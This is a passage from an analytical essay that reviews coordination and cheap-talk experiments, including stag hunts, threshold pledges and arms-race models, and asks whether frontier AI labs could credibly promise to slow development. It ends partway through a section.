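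People apparently treat a public event as "out there" for everyone, and infer the layers of knowledge from that when they need them. This supports Lewis's account, which is based on reasons to believe. The studies had 60 and 57 usable participants, who judged other people's beliefs with no money at stake. The 17.5 percent also matters, because it means some people infer common knowledge from private news.

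### Advice given privately, in print or aloud

In the minimum effort game, or weak-link game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest number in the group. In one version, a player earns 6 plus the lowest number, minus the distance between her own number and the lowest. If everyone picks 7, each earns 13. A player who picks 1 earns 7 whatever the others do, and one who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns 1. Picking 7 is better than picking 1 if the chance that everyone else picks 7 is above 50 percent. In a pair, the partner must therefore be more than 50 percent likely to pick 7, but in a group of nine, each of the other eight must be more than about 92 percent likely to. Groups of 9 and 14 that played this game repeatedly have always ended up at the lowest numbers.

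Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, had successive groups play the game, each leaving advice for the next. Newcomers either received the advice privately, could all read everyone's advice and knew that the others could too, or heard it read aloud. According to *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012), only the groups that heard the advice read aloud settled on the best equilibrium. Groups whose members all had the same advice on paper, and knew that the others had it too, ended up at the worst.

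The gap is large for two conditions that look almost identical. A player with a sheet of paper may doubt that the others have read theirs or paid attention, and with several players a small doubt about each is enough to make a low number the safer choice. The content of the advice also mattered, because many players told their successors to pick the safe low number.

A follow-up study involving Chaudhuri gave groups of five an outside recommendation instead. When the groups changed every round, the recommendation failed even when it was read aloud, and only a larger bonus that was publicly announced produced the best outcome. Groups that stayed together generally reached that outcome without help. Frontier labs face the same few rivals year after year, so they are more like the fixed groups, at least while the race moves slowly enough for them to learn from one another's choices.

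Devetag and colleagues' own experiment suggests the opposite. Ninety students in Rome played the game in pairs for thirteen rounds, with a new partner each round. After the third round, most students received a suggestion to pick 7 and a reminder that both partners would earn the maximum if they did. One group saw the message privately on their screens before each remaining round. Another saw it, forwarded it to their partner with a click, and received a notice that the partner had read it. A third heard the experimenter read it aloud once. Before round 4, the students also forecast the session's average choice.

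| How the suggestion arrived | Pairs in which both picked 7, rounds 4–13 | Average forecast for round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 13.8% | 4.57 |
| Privately, on each screen | 27.3% | 5.47 |
| Forwarded to the partner, with a receipt | 52% | 6.18 |
| Read aloud once | 28.8% | 5.88 |

A private suggestion did as well as a public one, and a private exchange with a receipt did much better than either. Devetag and colleagues did not expect this. One explanation is that the screens repeated the message every round while the announcement came only once, but the private exchange was already ahead in round 4, right after the announcement. About 80 percent of the students who had exchanged messages then picked 7, against 60 percent of those who had heard the message read aloud. With 26 and 18 students in the two groups, that difference could be due to chance. The gap over all ten rounds is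 larger, but the tests behind it seem to count each student's repeated choices as if they came from different people.

The forecasts suggest another explanation. Students who saw the suggestion privately expected higher numbers from the others, so many probably guessed that everyone had seen it. Those who exchanged messages also received the suggestion under their partner's name, which made it look a little like a promise. And a player in a pair has only one person to worry about, so a receipt from that person gives her all the information she needs, while a receipt from one member of a large group would give her very little.

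### Public and private readings of a danger

The messages so far were about what to do or about the existence of an opportunity. Labs may also receive evidence about the danger itself, and it could matter whether they all see the same test result or each rely on their own. The theory of global games addresses this question. Let y be the severity of the danger, and suppose that racing alone is worth 5 − y and joint racing 4 − y, while joint restraint is still worth 4 and restraint alone 0. Setting y to 2 gives the payoffs in the two-lab table. When y is below 1, racing is best whatever the rival does, and when y is above 4, restraint is best whatever the rival does. In between, a lab should choose restraint if the chance that its rival will do the same is above (4 − y)/3.

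If both labs see y exactly, and know that both do, joint racing and joint restraint are both equilibria everywhere between 1 and 4. If each lab instead has its own slightly inaccurate reading, a lab that reads 1.1 would need to be about 97 percent sure of its rival's restraint to hold back. But the rival's reading is as likely to be lower as higher, and may well be below 1, where the rival certainly races. The lab therefore races. A lab that reads 1.2 then races too, and the argument continues upwards until the required confidence falls to a half, at y = 2.5. Similar reasoning runs downwards from 4, so the theory predicts restraint above 2.5 and racing below it. At y = 2 both labs race, although both know the danger almost exactly and would prefer joint restraint.

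Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested predictions of this kind in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, using a game modelled on speculative attacks, in which traders profit from selling a currency if enough of them sell at once. In some sessions all players received the same information about the state of the economy, and in others each player received a private signal. Players used cutoffs in both conditions, and with private signals these were close to the cutoffs the theory predicts. With common information, the cutoffs moved towards the outcome that was best for the players, which in the example above means restraint at values of y somewhat below 2.5. But the differences were small, and the outcome was about equally predictable in both conditions.

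Private news did far more damage in the bakery experiment than in the trading one, probably because a baker with private knowledge didn't know whether the butcher had heard the price, while a trader with a private signal knew that every other trader had one too and was unsure only of the exact figure. If labs know that all their rivals run similar safety tests, publishing the results may change less than one would think. It would change more if some labs suspected that others weren't testing, or weren't telling their executives the results. Publication may also lead people to rely on a figure more than its accuracy warrants.

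### Acting as if everyone knew

In the canteen experiment by Bolander and colleagues, players lost most of their money by mistaking shared knowledge for common knowledge. The 680 players, recruited online, each began with 10 dollars and lost up to 9.21 dollars in any round in which one colleague went to the canteen and the other to the office. Two players who always went to their offices would have kept 9.80 dollars, but the average player kept 2.36 dollars. Only 46 of the 340 pairs got through all ten rounds with any money left.

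Most mismatches happened when players arrived close to 9:00. When both colleagues arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80 percent of the time. Players who arrived at 8:50, when the other person might be arriving at 9:00, chose the canteen about half the time, and nearly half of the pairs that included a player who arrived then failed to match. Experience didn't solve the problem. After a bad round, online players avoided the canteen a little more often, which only moved the mismatches to earlier arrival times.

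Afterwards, 89 percent of participants said that someone who arrives at 8:10 has common knowledge that both are in time for coffee. Some may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. But when the researchers asked which arrival time the two could have agreed on as safe for the canteen, fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that there is none.

Calling these players irrational would be unfair, because the office strategy earns 9.80 dollars only if the partner follows it too, and anyone who went to the office at 8:20 would usually have left a colleague waiting in the canteen. Still, the experiment shows a risk that Rubinstein's electronic mail game leaves out. When players share too little knowledge in the canteen game, some take the risky action and others don't, whereas in Rubinstein's game nobody takes it.

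### Who needs the publicity

Two lab heads who know each other may not need a public statement. If the results from Rome carry over, a direct exchange in which each confirms what the other has said could do more than a press release. With five labs, private talks between every pair take ten conversations, and each head hears only four of them. She knows what each rival has told her, but not what they have told one another. A joint statement or a single meeting of all five removes that uncertainty, and its value grows with every lab or government that has to take part.

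A message also has to be fully public to do this. People who read a leaked memo or hear a remark at a private dinner are in the position of the colleague who arrives at 8:50, since each has to guess who else knows about it and has taken it seriously. Some might slow down because of it while others carried on.

Steven Pinker, a co-author of the 2014 and 2026 studies, wrote a book on common knowledge, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows ...* (2025), which he summarises in *From Game Theory to Gossip*. He told the online magazine Persuasion that people often coordinate without literal common knowledge because one option stands out, an option game theorists call a focal point. His example is Sweden's change from driving on the left to the right, which worked because everyone switched at a single, widely announced moment. A statement that AI development should slow down leaves each lab to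 guess how much the others think they should slow, and from when. A public statement that named a date and a limit would give the labs the same date and limit to expect of each other.

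## Does talk that binds nobody change what people do?

A lab that announces when and how far it will slow down can still ignore its announcement, so in theory the announcement need not change anything. Adding free, non-binding messages to a game leaves all its equilibria in place, because if everyone expects the others to ignore the messages, nobody gains by heeding them. Both labs in the two-lab game could promise restraint and then race, and each would be making its best reply to the other.

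Economists have tested whether people ignore such promises. In the experiments below, players announce what they themselves intend to do, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues gave their players advice from earlier groups. Such announcements help most when a speaker would want to keep her promise if the others believed it, and are much less reliable when she would gain by breaking it.

### Groups that cannot talk

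*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 people played the minimum effort game with the payoffs given earlier, at 10 cents a point. A player pays 10 cents to raise her number by one, and gets 20 cents back if the group's lowest number also rises by one.

A player in this game who drops below the others lowers her own earnings too, so nobody can profit by cheating. The groups still failed to reach the best outcome. Without talk, the players had little reason for the confidence in one another that a group that large requires. Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) note that the original conclusion rests on only seven independent observations, but later experiments with large groups have repeated the result many times.

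### Two players and one message

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, studied games played in pairs. In one, a stag hunt, each player chose between a safe action, which paid the same whatever the partner did, and a risky one, which paid more if both took it. Before choosing, either one player or both could announce an intended action.

Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, compare their results with those of similar experiments by Burton, Loomes and Sefton; Duffy and Feltovich; Charness; and Clark, Kay and Sefton. The table gives the share of pairs that reached the best outcome. A dash means the paper gives no figure for that condition.

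| Experiment | No messages | One player sends | Both players send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| Burton, Loomes and Sefton | – | 52% | 34% |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 61% | 84% | – |
| Charness | – | 86% | – |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton, game based on Cooper's | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton, standard stag hunt | – | – | 19% |

Messages helped wherever the table allows a comparison with silence. But when both players sent messages, the rates ran from 19 to 91 percent, and much of that spread probably comes from the payoffs. In the games with rates of 91 and 70 percent, a player who meant to play safe had no reason to mislead her partner. In the game with a rate of 19 percent, she did have a reason, as Aumann had pointed out in an objection to relying on such messages. The two-lab game gives a racing lab the same reason to mislead, since it gets 3 if its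 rival restrains and only 2 if it doesn't. The 19 percent result is therefore more relevant to AI than the 91 percent result.

To explain why messages help at all, Ellingsen and Östling use a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest player chooses at random. A one-step thinker assumes her partner chooses at random, and a two-step thinker assumes her partner is a one-step thinker. All players tell the truth when they would gain nothing by lying.

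In the two-lab game without messages, a one-step thinker expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so she races. A two-step thinker expects this and races too. But if a one-step thinker hears her partner promise restraint, she believes it and restrains. A two-step thinker foresees this, so she promises restraint and keeps the promise, which gets her the payoff of 4.

In this model, two messages can also do better than one. If only the one-step thinker can speak, she still expects her partner to choose at random, so she races. If both can speak, her partner's promise can reassure her. Burton, Loomes and Sefton asked some players for their complete plans. By far the most common plan was to announce the risky action and take it only if the partner announced it too. Demis Hassabis's remark at Davos about a pause was conditional in the same way.

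The evidence on two-way talk is more mixed than this model implies. Burton, Loomes and Sefton found that it did worse than one-way talk, and both they and Cooper's team found large differences between sessions, because early rounds influenced later ones. In *Communication in Games*, a survey of such experiments, Agranov finds that one-way messages are highly effective in stag hunts with equal payoffs and that two-way messages are less consistent.

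Two-way talk also does badly in the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want their choices to match but each prefers a different match. Pairs in a 1989 experiment by Cooper and colleagues coordinated 48 percent of the time without messages, 55 percent when both could announce a choice and 95 percent when only one could. When only one player speaks, the other can go along with the proposal.

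Labs that all wanted to slow down could still disagree about how. A lab with a small lead might propose a cap on training new models, while a lab that is behind might prefer a rule about releasing them. A joint statement that one organisation drafts and the others sign avoids some of this, since the signatories respond to a single proposal. Such a statement cannot help much if the proposal benefits only some of them. When Agranov ran a version of the stag hunt in which only one player gained from reaching the efficient outcome, messages had little effect.

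### Groups that need everyone

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested the effect of messages in groups of nine, with 252 participants across 28 sessions of eight rounds each. In 16 sessions, each player sent a message before every round indicating which number from 1 to 7 she planned to pick. Everyone then saw how many players had sent each number, without names.

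Some groups played the minimum effort game with the payoffs used by van Huyck and colleagues. Others played a version in which earnings depended on the group's median choice, so up to four of the nine players could pick low numbers without lowering the median from 7. In both versions, messages helped groups coordinate on the best outcome. Players often did what they had announced, although their announcements were seldom unanimous and changed from round to round. Blume and Ortmann suggest that some players may have used the messages to negotiate.

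If one reckless lab can cause a disaster that harms everyone, restraint is like the minimum effort game, and a single exception defeats the purpose. If each lab that slows down reduces the danger, for example because the pace of progress depends on how many labs are pushing it, restraint is closer to the median game and can still work with a few exceptions. A joint statement would work much more easily in the second case.

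The economists Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber, whom Ellingsen and Östling quote, concluded that large groups can reach the best outcome, but that "players must all send messages and have public knowledge of messages". One silent player can prevent this. Suppose you are in a group of nine, seven of the others announce 7, and you believe them. The eighth says nothing, and you think she is equally likely to pick any number. Going from 3 to 4 costs you 10 cents and earns you 20 cents if she picks 4 or higher, which has a 4/7 chance. Going from 4 to 5 costs the same, but the chance of earning the 20 cents is only 3/7. So you pick 4, although eight of the nine players may be willing to pick 7.

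A frontier lab that declines to sign a statement could have the same effect on the signatories, even if it privately intends to slow down. In the experiment, the silent player only has to send a number to fix this. A lab may stay silent because it fears antitrust trouble or its investors, or because it intends to race, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Costly signals, which are acts that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean them, can also help people coordinate. Blume and Ortmann review earlier experiments in which players had to bid for the right to take part, or pay a fixed fee, and then coordinated on the best outcome without talking. A player who pays more to enter than a bad outcome would earn her must expect a better one, and the other players can work that out.

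### When breaking a promise pays

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by breaking a promise to cooperate, even if the others believe it. If people cared only about their own payoffs, talk would not change what they do.

Talk that binds nobody often changes what people do in experiments. In games where players can gain by cheating, cooperation without talk typically starts fairly high and falls over the rounds. Letting players talk usually raises it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) review this work in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* and find that the effect is much less reliable than in coordination games, where short written messages are usually enough. When players can gain by cheating, talk works best face to face in small groups, whose members can discuss their problem and ask one another for promises that they will feel morally bound to keep. It also works when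 players can punish those who cheat.

This gives some reason to prefer a meeting between heads of labs to an exchange of press releases. But the students in these experiments make the promise and the decision themselves. A chief executive who feels bound by a promise still has a board, investors and perhaps a successor who never made it. A published statement has almost none of the features that make talk increase cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, unless it also leads to meetings or penalties.

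### Pledges against a known and an unknown danger

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment shows that the same kind of pledge can hold in one situation and fail in another. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. The instructions did not mention the climate. Players had to buy poker chips for a joint project, and if the group bought too few, every member lost money.

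Each of the ten players began with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw all the proposals and pledges and knew they were not binding. Then the players contributed at the same time, once, for real money. They had practised five times with other groups.

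If all ten give 15 chips, each pays €6, receives €7.50 from the project and ends with €32.50. A player who gives nothing while the others give 15 cuts the total to 135 and ends with €22.75. If nobody gives anything, everyone ends with €16. One player can't prevent the loss alone, so giving nothing is an equilibrium too. This makes it an assurance game, in which anyone who cheats suffers the loss she causes.

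In another version, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with equal probability, and a computerised wheel picked it after everyone had contributed. Each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the payment from the project. An expensive chip costs €1, so a player who cares only about her own earnings won't contribute one, though it is worth €2 to the ten players together. Without expensive chips the group can't get past 100, so the loss is certain, and even the cheap chips return less to a contributor than they cost. If everyone gave 20 chips, each would end with €30, but a player who held back her ten expensive chips could expect €38.

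In two further versions, the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, and the threshold was known in one and unknown in the other. Each version had ten groups. The table gives averages across groups, with the ten members' pledges added together.

| What the players knew | Proposed target | Total pledged | Total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
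| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Pledges were much the same in all four versions, so they did not reveal which groups would succeed. Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, but gave about half of what they pledged. Among players who knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had pledged. Among those who did not, 82 percent of the players who knew the size of the loss gave less than they had pledged, as did 75 percent of those who did not know it.

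Barrett and Dannenberg asked the players about their reasons afterwards. Those who knew the threshold trusted one another more, because each could see that the others had a strong incentive to keep their word. Those who did not know it used their messages to influence the rest. The best target for the group was 200 chips, but only about a third proposed it, because many thought a lower number would be more believable and draw larger contributions.

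Even with a known threshold, two groups failed, each because one member gave far less than promised. The groups with an unknown threshold contributed more than the theory predicted, which was nothing. About a third of these players gave nothing, but slightly more gave exactly ten chips, presumably the cheap ones. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that an uncertain threshold also produces more cooperation than having no threshold.

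### Why an unknown threshold matters for AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could cause a catastrophe, and some people doubt that any lab is near that point. A lab deciding whether to train a slightly larger model is like a player holding an expensive chip. The lab estimates that training the model would add a little to the chance of disaster, but it would get all the commercial benefit.

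The experiment also suggests that people trying to slow AI down may be focusing on the wrong uncertainty. Many public warnings concern how bad the outcome could be. Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference to the students' cooperation, but not knowing where the danger began ruined it. If a statement persuaded every lab that AI could be disastrous but left them all guessing when, the labs might sign it sincerely and still show little restraint.

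Narrowing the range of possible thresholds would help. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail when it was large, with a sharp line between the two, and their new experiment confirmed this. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the line falls where the range is about 16 chips wide. If the threshold lay between 143 and 157, for example, each chip in that range would cut the chance of the loss by about seven percentage points. Counting the €0.05 from the project, each chip would be worth €1.12 to its buyer, more than the €1 it costs. If labs learned from research roughly which capabilities are dangerous, their promises could therefore become more credible, even if they learned nothing about how bad a disaster would be.

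A larger loss would also help. With the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, an expensive chip repays its buyer if the loss is at least €95 per player, since one percentage point is then worth at least €0.95. The players are then back in an assurance game, even though they know no more about the threshold. I think this is the strongest reply to a pessimistic reading of the experiment, because people who fear extinction consider it far worse than slowing down. But the reply applies only to decision-makers who share that view. A company that treats a disaster as the end of its profits, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do, may still be in the €15 version of the game.

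The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. Chips add up, so one player's large contribution can make up for another's small one, but one lab's restraint may not offset another's recklessness. A student who kept her chips deprived the others only of their share of what those chips would have added to the project, whereas a lab that keeps racing can also take its rivals' customers. Both differences make cooperation harder for the labs. But labs, unlike the students, don't have to make a single blind choice.

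### Role-played AI races

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players usually form four teams, which represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn the teams negotiate, choose policies and divide their research effort between safety and more capable AI. They choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some choices secret. A team that reaches the most advanced level of AI, defined as transforming society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe.

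Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When teams did reach one, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little work into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Companies also spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, while putting most of their research into capabilities.

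In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of delaying because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it. The players were aware of these concerns. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five games were held at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Many of these players probably had the same private doubts that lab researchers report, but they raced anyway once they had a team and a victory condition.

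I would not put much weight on the frequencies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped design the game, ran it, judged the results of players' moves and then wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could have pushed the stories in particular directions. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory. There was no comparison group that played without negotiating, so we can't tell from these games whether talk helped. The teams also had their own victory conditions, and a game that ends after a few hours leaves no time to punish someone who cheats on the last turn.

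The games are more useful for showing how agreements fail. When talks began late, with one side close to the most advanced AI, the two governments usually couldn't agree on terms, and some of the hasty agreements they did reach ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. Outcomes were better when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the final result usually depended on a dice roll, because an agreement to go slowly doesn't guarantee that anyone has solved the safety problem.

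### From students to labs

Most of the evidence on messages comes from students playing for small sums. All but one of the 20 earlier studies that Barrett and Dannenberg list used students. A session of Blume and Ortmann's game took about half an hour, and a player could earn at most $1.30 a round. It isn't obvious which way larger stakes would push the results, since they raise both the loss from a disaster and the reward for cheating.

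Barrett and Dannenberg's students were also anonymous. They knew one another only by the letters A to J and would never have to face someone they had let down. Heads of labs know one another, in some cases for many years, and will deal with one another again. This could make their promises more credible than a student's, or less credible where they already distrust each other. Their messages are vaguer too. "I will pick 7" has one meaning, but a lab that promises to "pace" its development can later claim that almost anything it did was pacing.

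The most important difference is probably that the players could see the payoffs. Everyone in a session had the same table and knew that the others had it, so when a player promised to pick 7, the others could see that doing so was in her interest. A lab can't look up what racing alone is worth to its rival. Hu and colleagues, whose experiment Agranov describes, came closer to this by giving players in the battle of the sexes private information about how much they valued each outcome. Players exaggerated, but when they could write freely instead of choosing from a fixed list of messages, they coordinated 85 percent of the time and earned almost twice as much. Both players in that game lose if they fail to match, so the result is encouraging for labs that want to slow down but disagree about the terms. It is less encouraging for a lab whose rival would rather race alone.

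## When should a rival disbelieve a promise of restraint?

A lab that hears its rival promise to slow down can't see the rival's payoffs, but it can ask what the rival would gain by lying. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, propose two tests for a message that the speaker can send without giving anything up. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once she thinks the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

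In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants, and Susan says she is going to the second. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would gain nothing by sending him to the second. Her message passes both tests, so Roberto should believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both, since the speaker gains by breaking it and wants the listener to cooperate whatever she plans to do.

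In the two-lab game, a promise of restraint passes only one of the tests. If Lab B believes Lab A's promise and restrains, A gets 4 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But even if A plans to race, it gets 3 if B restrains and 2 if B races. A would therefore promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep the promise, and B learns nothing from it. Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a stag hunt with the same structure.

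The racing lab's extra point comes from being ahead. Askell and colleagues list what the first company to develop a technology can gain, such as trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They also say that coming second has advantages, such as free use of the leader's research, and that these can be larger. If being ahead were worth nothing, the payoff of 3 would fall to 2 and a racing lab would have no reason to mislead anyone.

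A penalty can have the same effect. Suppose that breaking a public promise lowers a lab's payoff by 1.5 points, through fines or lost staff. A lab that promises restraint and then races gets at most 1.5, while a lab that races without promising anything gets 2. A lab that plans to race therefore does better by saying nothing, so the promise now passes both tests. With a penalty below 1 point, a false promise would still benefit the lab if its rival believed it.

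The threat to resume racing is a weaker penalty for cheating than it looks. Farrell and Rabin discuss two companies that could raise prices by both producing less. One proposes that they do this, with each free to return to full production if the other cheats. The proposal is self-committing if both care enough about future profits. It is not self-signalling, because even a company that intends to cheat gains from its rival's low output until the rival notices. It would be self-signalling only if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated. Labs that threaten only to resume racing don't meet that condition, and a cheat may also keep its head start.

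### Aumann's objection in the laboratory

Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still help the hunters. A player who expects others to believe her promise does best by keeping it, so believing promises can make them reliable.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. When messages were allowed, one player in each pair wrote down the action she intended to take before both chose. In one of his three stag hunts, as in the two-lab game, a player should cooperate only if she is at least 2/3 sure that her partner will. Pairs in that game reached the best outcome 84 percent of the time with a message and 21 percent without one. Across all three games, the rate without a message was 16 percent.

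The slips did not make people honest in general. When Charness used a prisoner's dilemma instead, senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but kept only 7 of their 71 promises. Both players cooperated in 2 percent of pairs.

In another version of the stag hunt, the sender chose her action before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. The order makes no obvious difference in theory, but the share of pairs that reached the best outcome fell to 38 percent. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating, and two remained mixed. With so few groups, the difference between this version and one with no messages was not statistically significant on Charness's strictest test. Still, the drop suggests receivers think harder about a sender's motives when she has already chosen. A lab that promises to pace itself after buying the chips for its next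 training run might meet the same suspicion.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much more support for Aumann. They had 160 people at the University of Manchester play two stag hunts, and ran further sessions with a third. The games differed in how much a player who chose the safe action gained when her partner took the risk. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions simultaneously by computer.

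| What a safe player gets if her partner takes the risk | Pairs in which both announced the risky action | Of those, pairs in which both took it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 148 of 200 | 137 (93%) |
| 200 points more | 130 of 200 | 32 (25%) |
| 200 points less | 25 of 100 | 18 (72%) |

The two-lab game resembles the one in the middle row. Given how the other players behaved there, a player would have earned the most by always announcing the risky action and never taking it. In the last row, players had a positive reason to be honest, and they mostly kept their agreements. But they announced the risky action only about half the time, and most pairs ended up with the safe outcome, which paid 900 points instead of 1,000. So credible talk can also help people settle on the worse equilibrium.

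The payoffs don't explain why the Barcelona students trusted promises so much more. Charness ran the game in the middle row with his own method, and 101 of 120 pairs reached the best outcome. He suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may be more reluctant to lie in writing, or that students in the two cities expected different things of one another, but he couldn't tell which explanation was right. If simultaneous messages are the reason, a written promise from one leading lab, followed by responses from the others, would be worth more than statements issued on the same day.

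### How a few committed racers spread fear

Everyone in these experiments could see everyone's payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that each know only their own payoffs and must decide whether to build new weapons. The model would apply to any similar coordination problem, including a race between two labs.

Joint restraint is worth 0 to each lab. A lab that restrains while its rival races loses d. A lab that races loses c, which can include both the expense and its own fear of a disaster, and gains μ if its rival has restrained. Each lab knows its own c, but only how likely each value is for its rival. A lab whose c is below μ, called a committed racer, races whatever it expects its rival to do. Any other lab prefers joint restraint to racing alone, but would rather race than be the only one to restrain.

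If a lab thinks that its rival will race with probability p, racing is the better choice when

c < (1 − p) × μ + p × d.

Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4 and c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. Five percent of labs are then committed racers. Every lab therefore knows that p, the probability that its rival races, is at least 5 percent, so racing is also better for any lab with a c below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88. Those labs make up 11 percent of the total, so p is at least 11 percent, and racing is better for any lab with a c below about 1.46, or 18 percent of labs. Repeating the calculation gives 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. Even a lab with a c of 7.9, which dislikes racing almost as much as being left behind, ends up racing.

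Making committed racers rarer doesn't prevent this. With the same spread of costs, the only equilibrium is for both labs to race, even if only one lab in a million is committed. The fear keeps spreading if there are enough slightly less keen labs at each step. Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c, where F(c) is the share of labs with a cost of c or less. Suppose instead that 5 percent of labs are committed racers and the other 95 percent have costs between 4 and 8. None of the other labs has a cost below 0.88, so the fear stops spreading at once, and 95 percent of labs can hold back.

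The fear also depends on both labs being unsure of each other's costs. If it were common knowledge that Lab B's cost was above 0.88, B could hold back, because the chance of facing a committed rival would be only 5 percent. Lab A would know this and could hold back too, unless it was itself committed. In the example, 89 percent of labs have a high enough cost. So if one lab could prove how little it wanted to race, that might be enough to calm both, even if the other proved nothing.

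### How costless messages can calm it

Proof of that kind is hard to get, so Baliga and Sjöström ask what unproven announcements can achieve. If labs that are keen to race were expected to say so while the others promised restraint, the keen labs would promise restraint too, because they also want their rivals to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström show that any equilibrium of this simple form still ends with everyone racing.

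They construct a subtler one in which labs fall into three groups:

- Reluctant labs, which have the highest costs, promise restraint and mean it.
- The keenest labs, including all the committed racers, promise restraint and then race.
- Moderately keen labs announce that they will race.

If both labs promise restraint, a lab that is reluctant to race restrains, but one that is among the keenest to race still races. If one promises restraint and the other announces racing, both race. If both announce racing, both restrain, because each has learned that the other is not a committed racer.

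Moderately keen labs gain by announcing that they will race. They care most about doing the same as their rival, and after that announcement they know exactly what the rival will do. If they promised restraint, they would have to either gamble on the rival's sincerity or race against every rival, sincere or not. The keenest labs will race whatever the rival does, so they promise restraint to make it more likely to hold back. Reluctant labs also promise restraint, because announcing that they will race would draw them into more races.

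This helps because it removes the moderately keen labs from the pool of those that promise restraint. They were the ones that carried the fear from the committed racers to everybody else. A reluctant lab that hears a promise now faces either another reluctant lab or one of the keenest, and it can afford the risk if the keenest are rare enough. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the labs in the example, while varying μ to change the share of committed racers, gives these results:

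| Committed racers | Labs that promise restraint and mean it | Labs that promise restraint, then race | Labs that announce racing | Chance that both labs restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 19% | 17% | 44% |
| 1% | 80% | 14% | 6% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 6% | 2% | 86% |

Without messages, the last column would be 0 in every row. By Baliga and Sjöström's theorem, the chance of restraint approaches 100 percent as committed racers become rarer, but in this example they have to be very rare for it to get close. When 5 percent of labs are committed racers, about 23 percent of the labs that promise restraint are lying, but a rival should still act on the promise.

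Baliga and Sjöström find examples of all three groups in history. Hitler signed a naval accord in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, with no intention of respecting it. Baliga and Sjöström describe Churchill's 1912 proposal to pause building warships as a sincere British promise that Germany rejected. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

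The result shows that talk can work even when lying carries no direct penalty, but not that labs would reach this arrangement. Two labs that had both just announced full speed would have to treat those announcements as a reason to slow down. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. And it assumes that the drawbacks of racing are the same for a lab whatever its rival does, which Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge is a real restriction. A lab's fear of causing a disaster probably matters less to its decision when a rival is creating the same danger anyway, and that would make holding back alone even less attractive.

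### When both sides doubt the same fact

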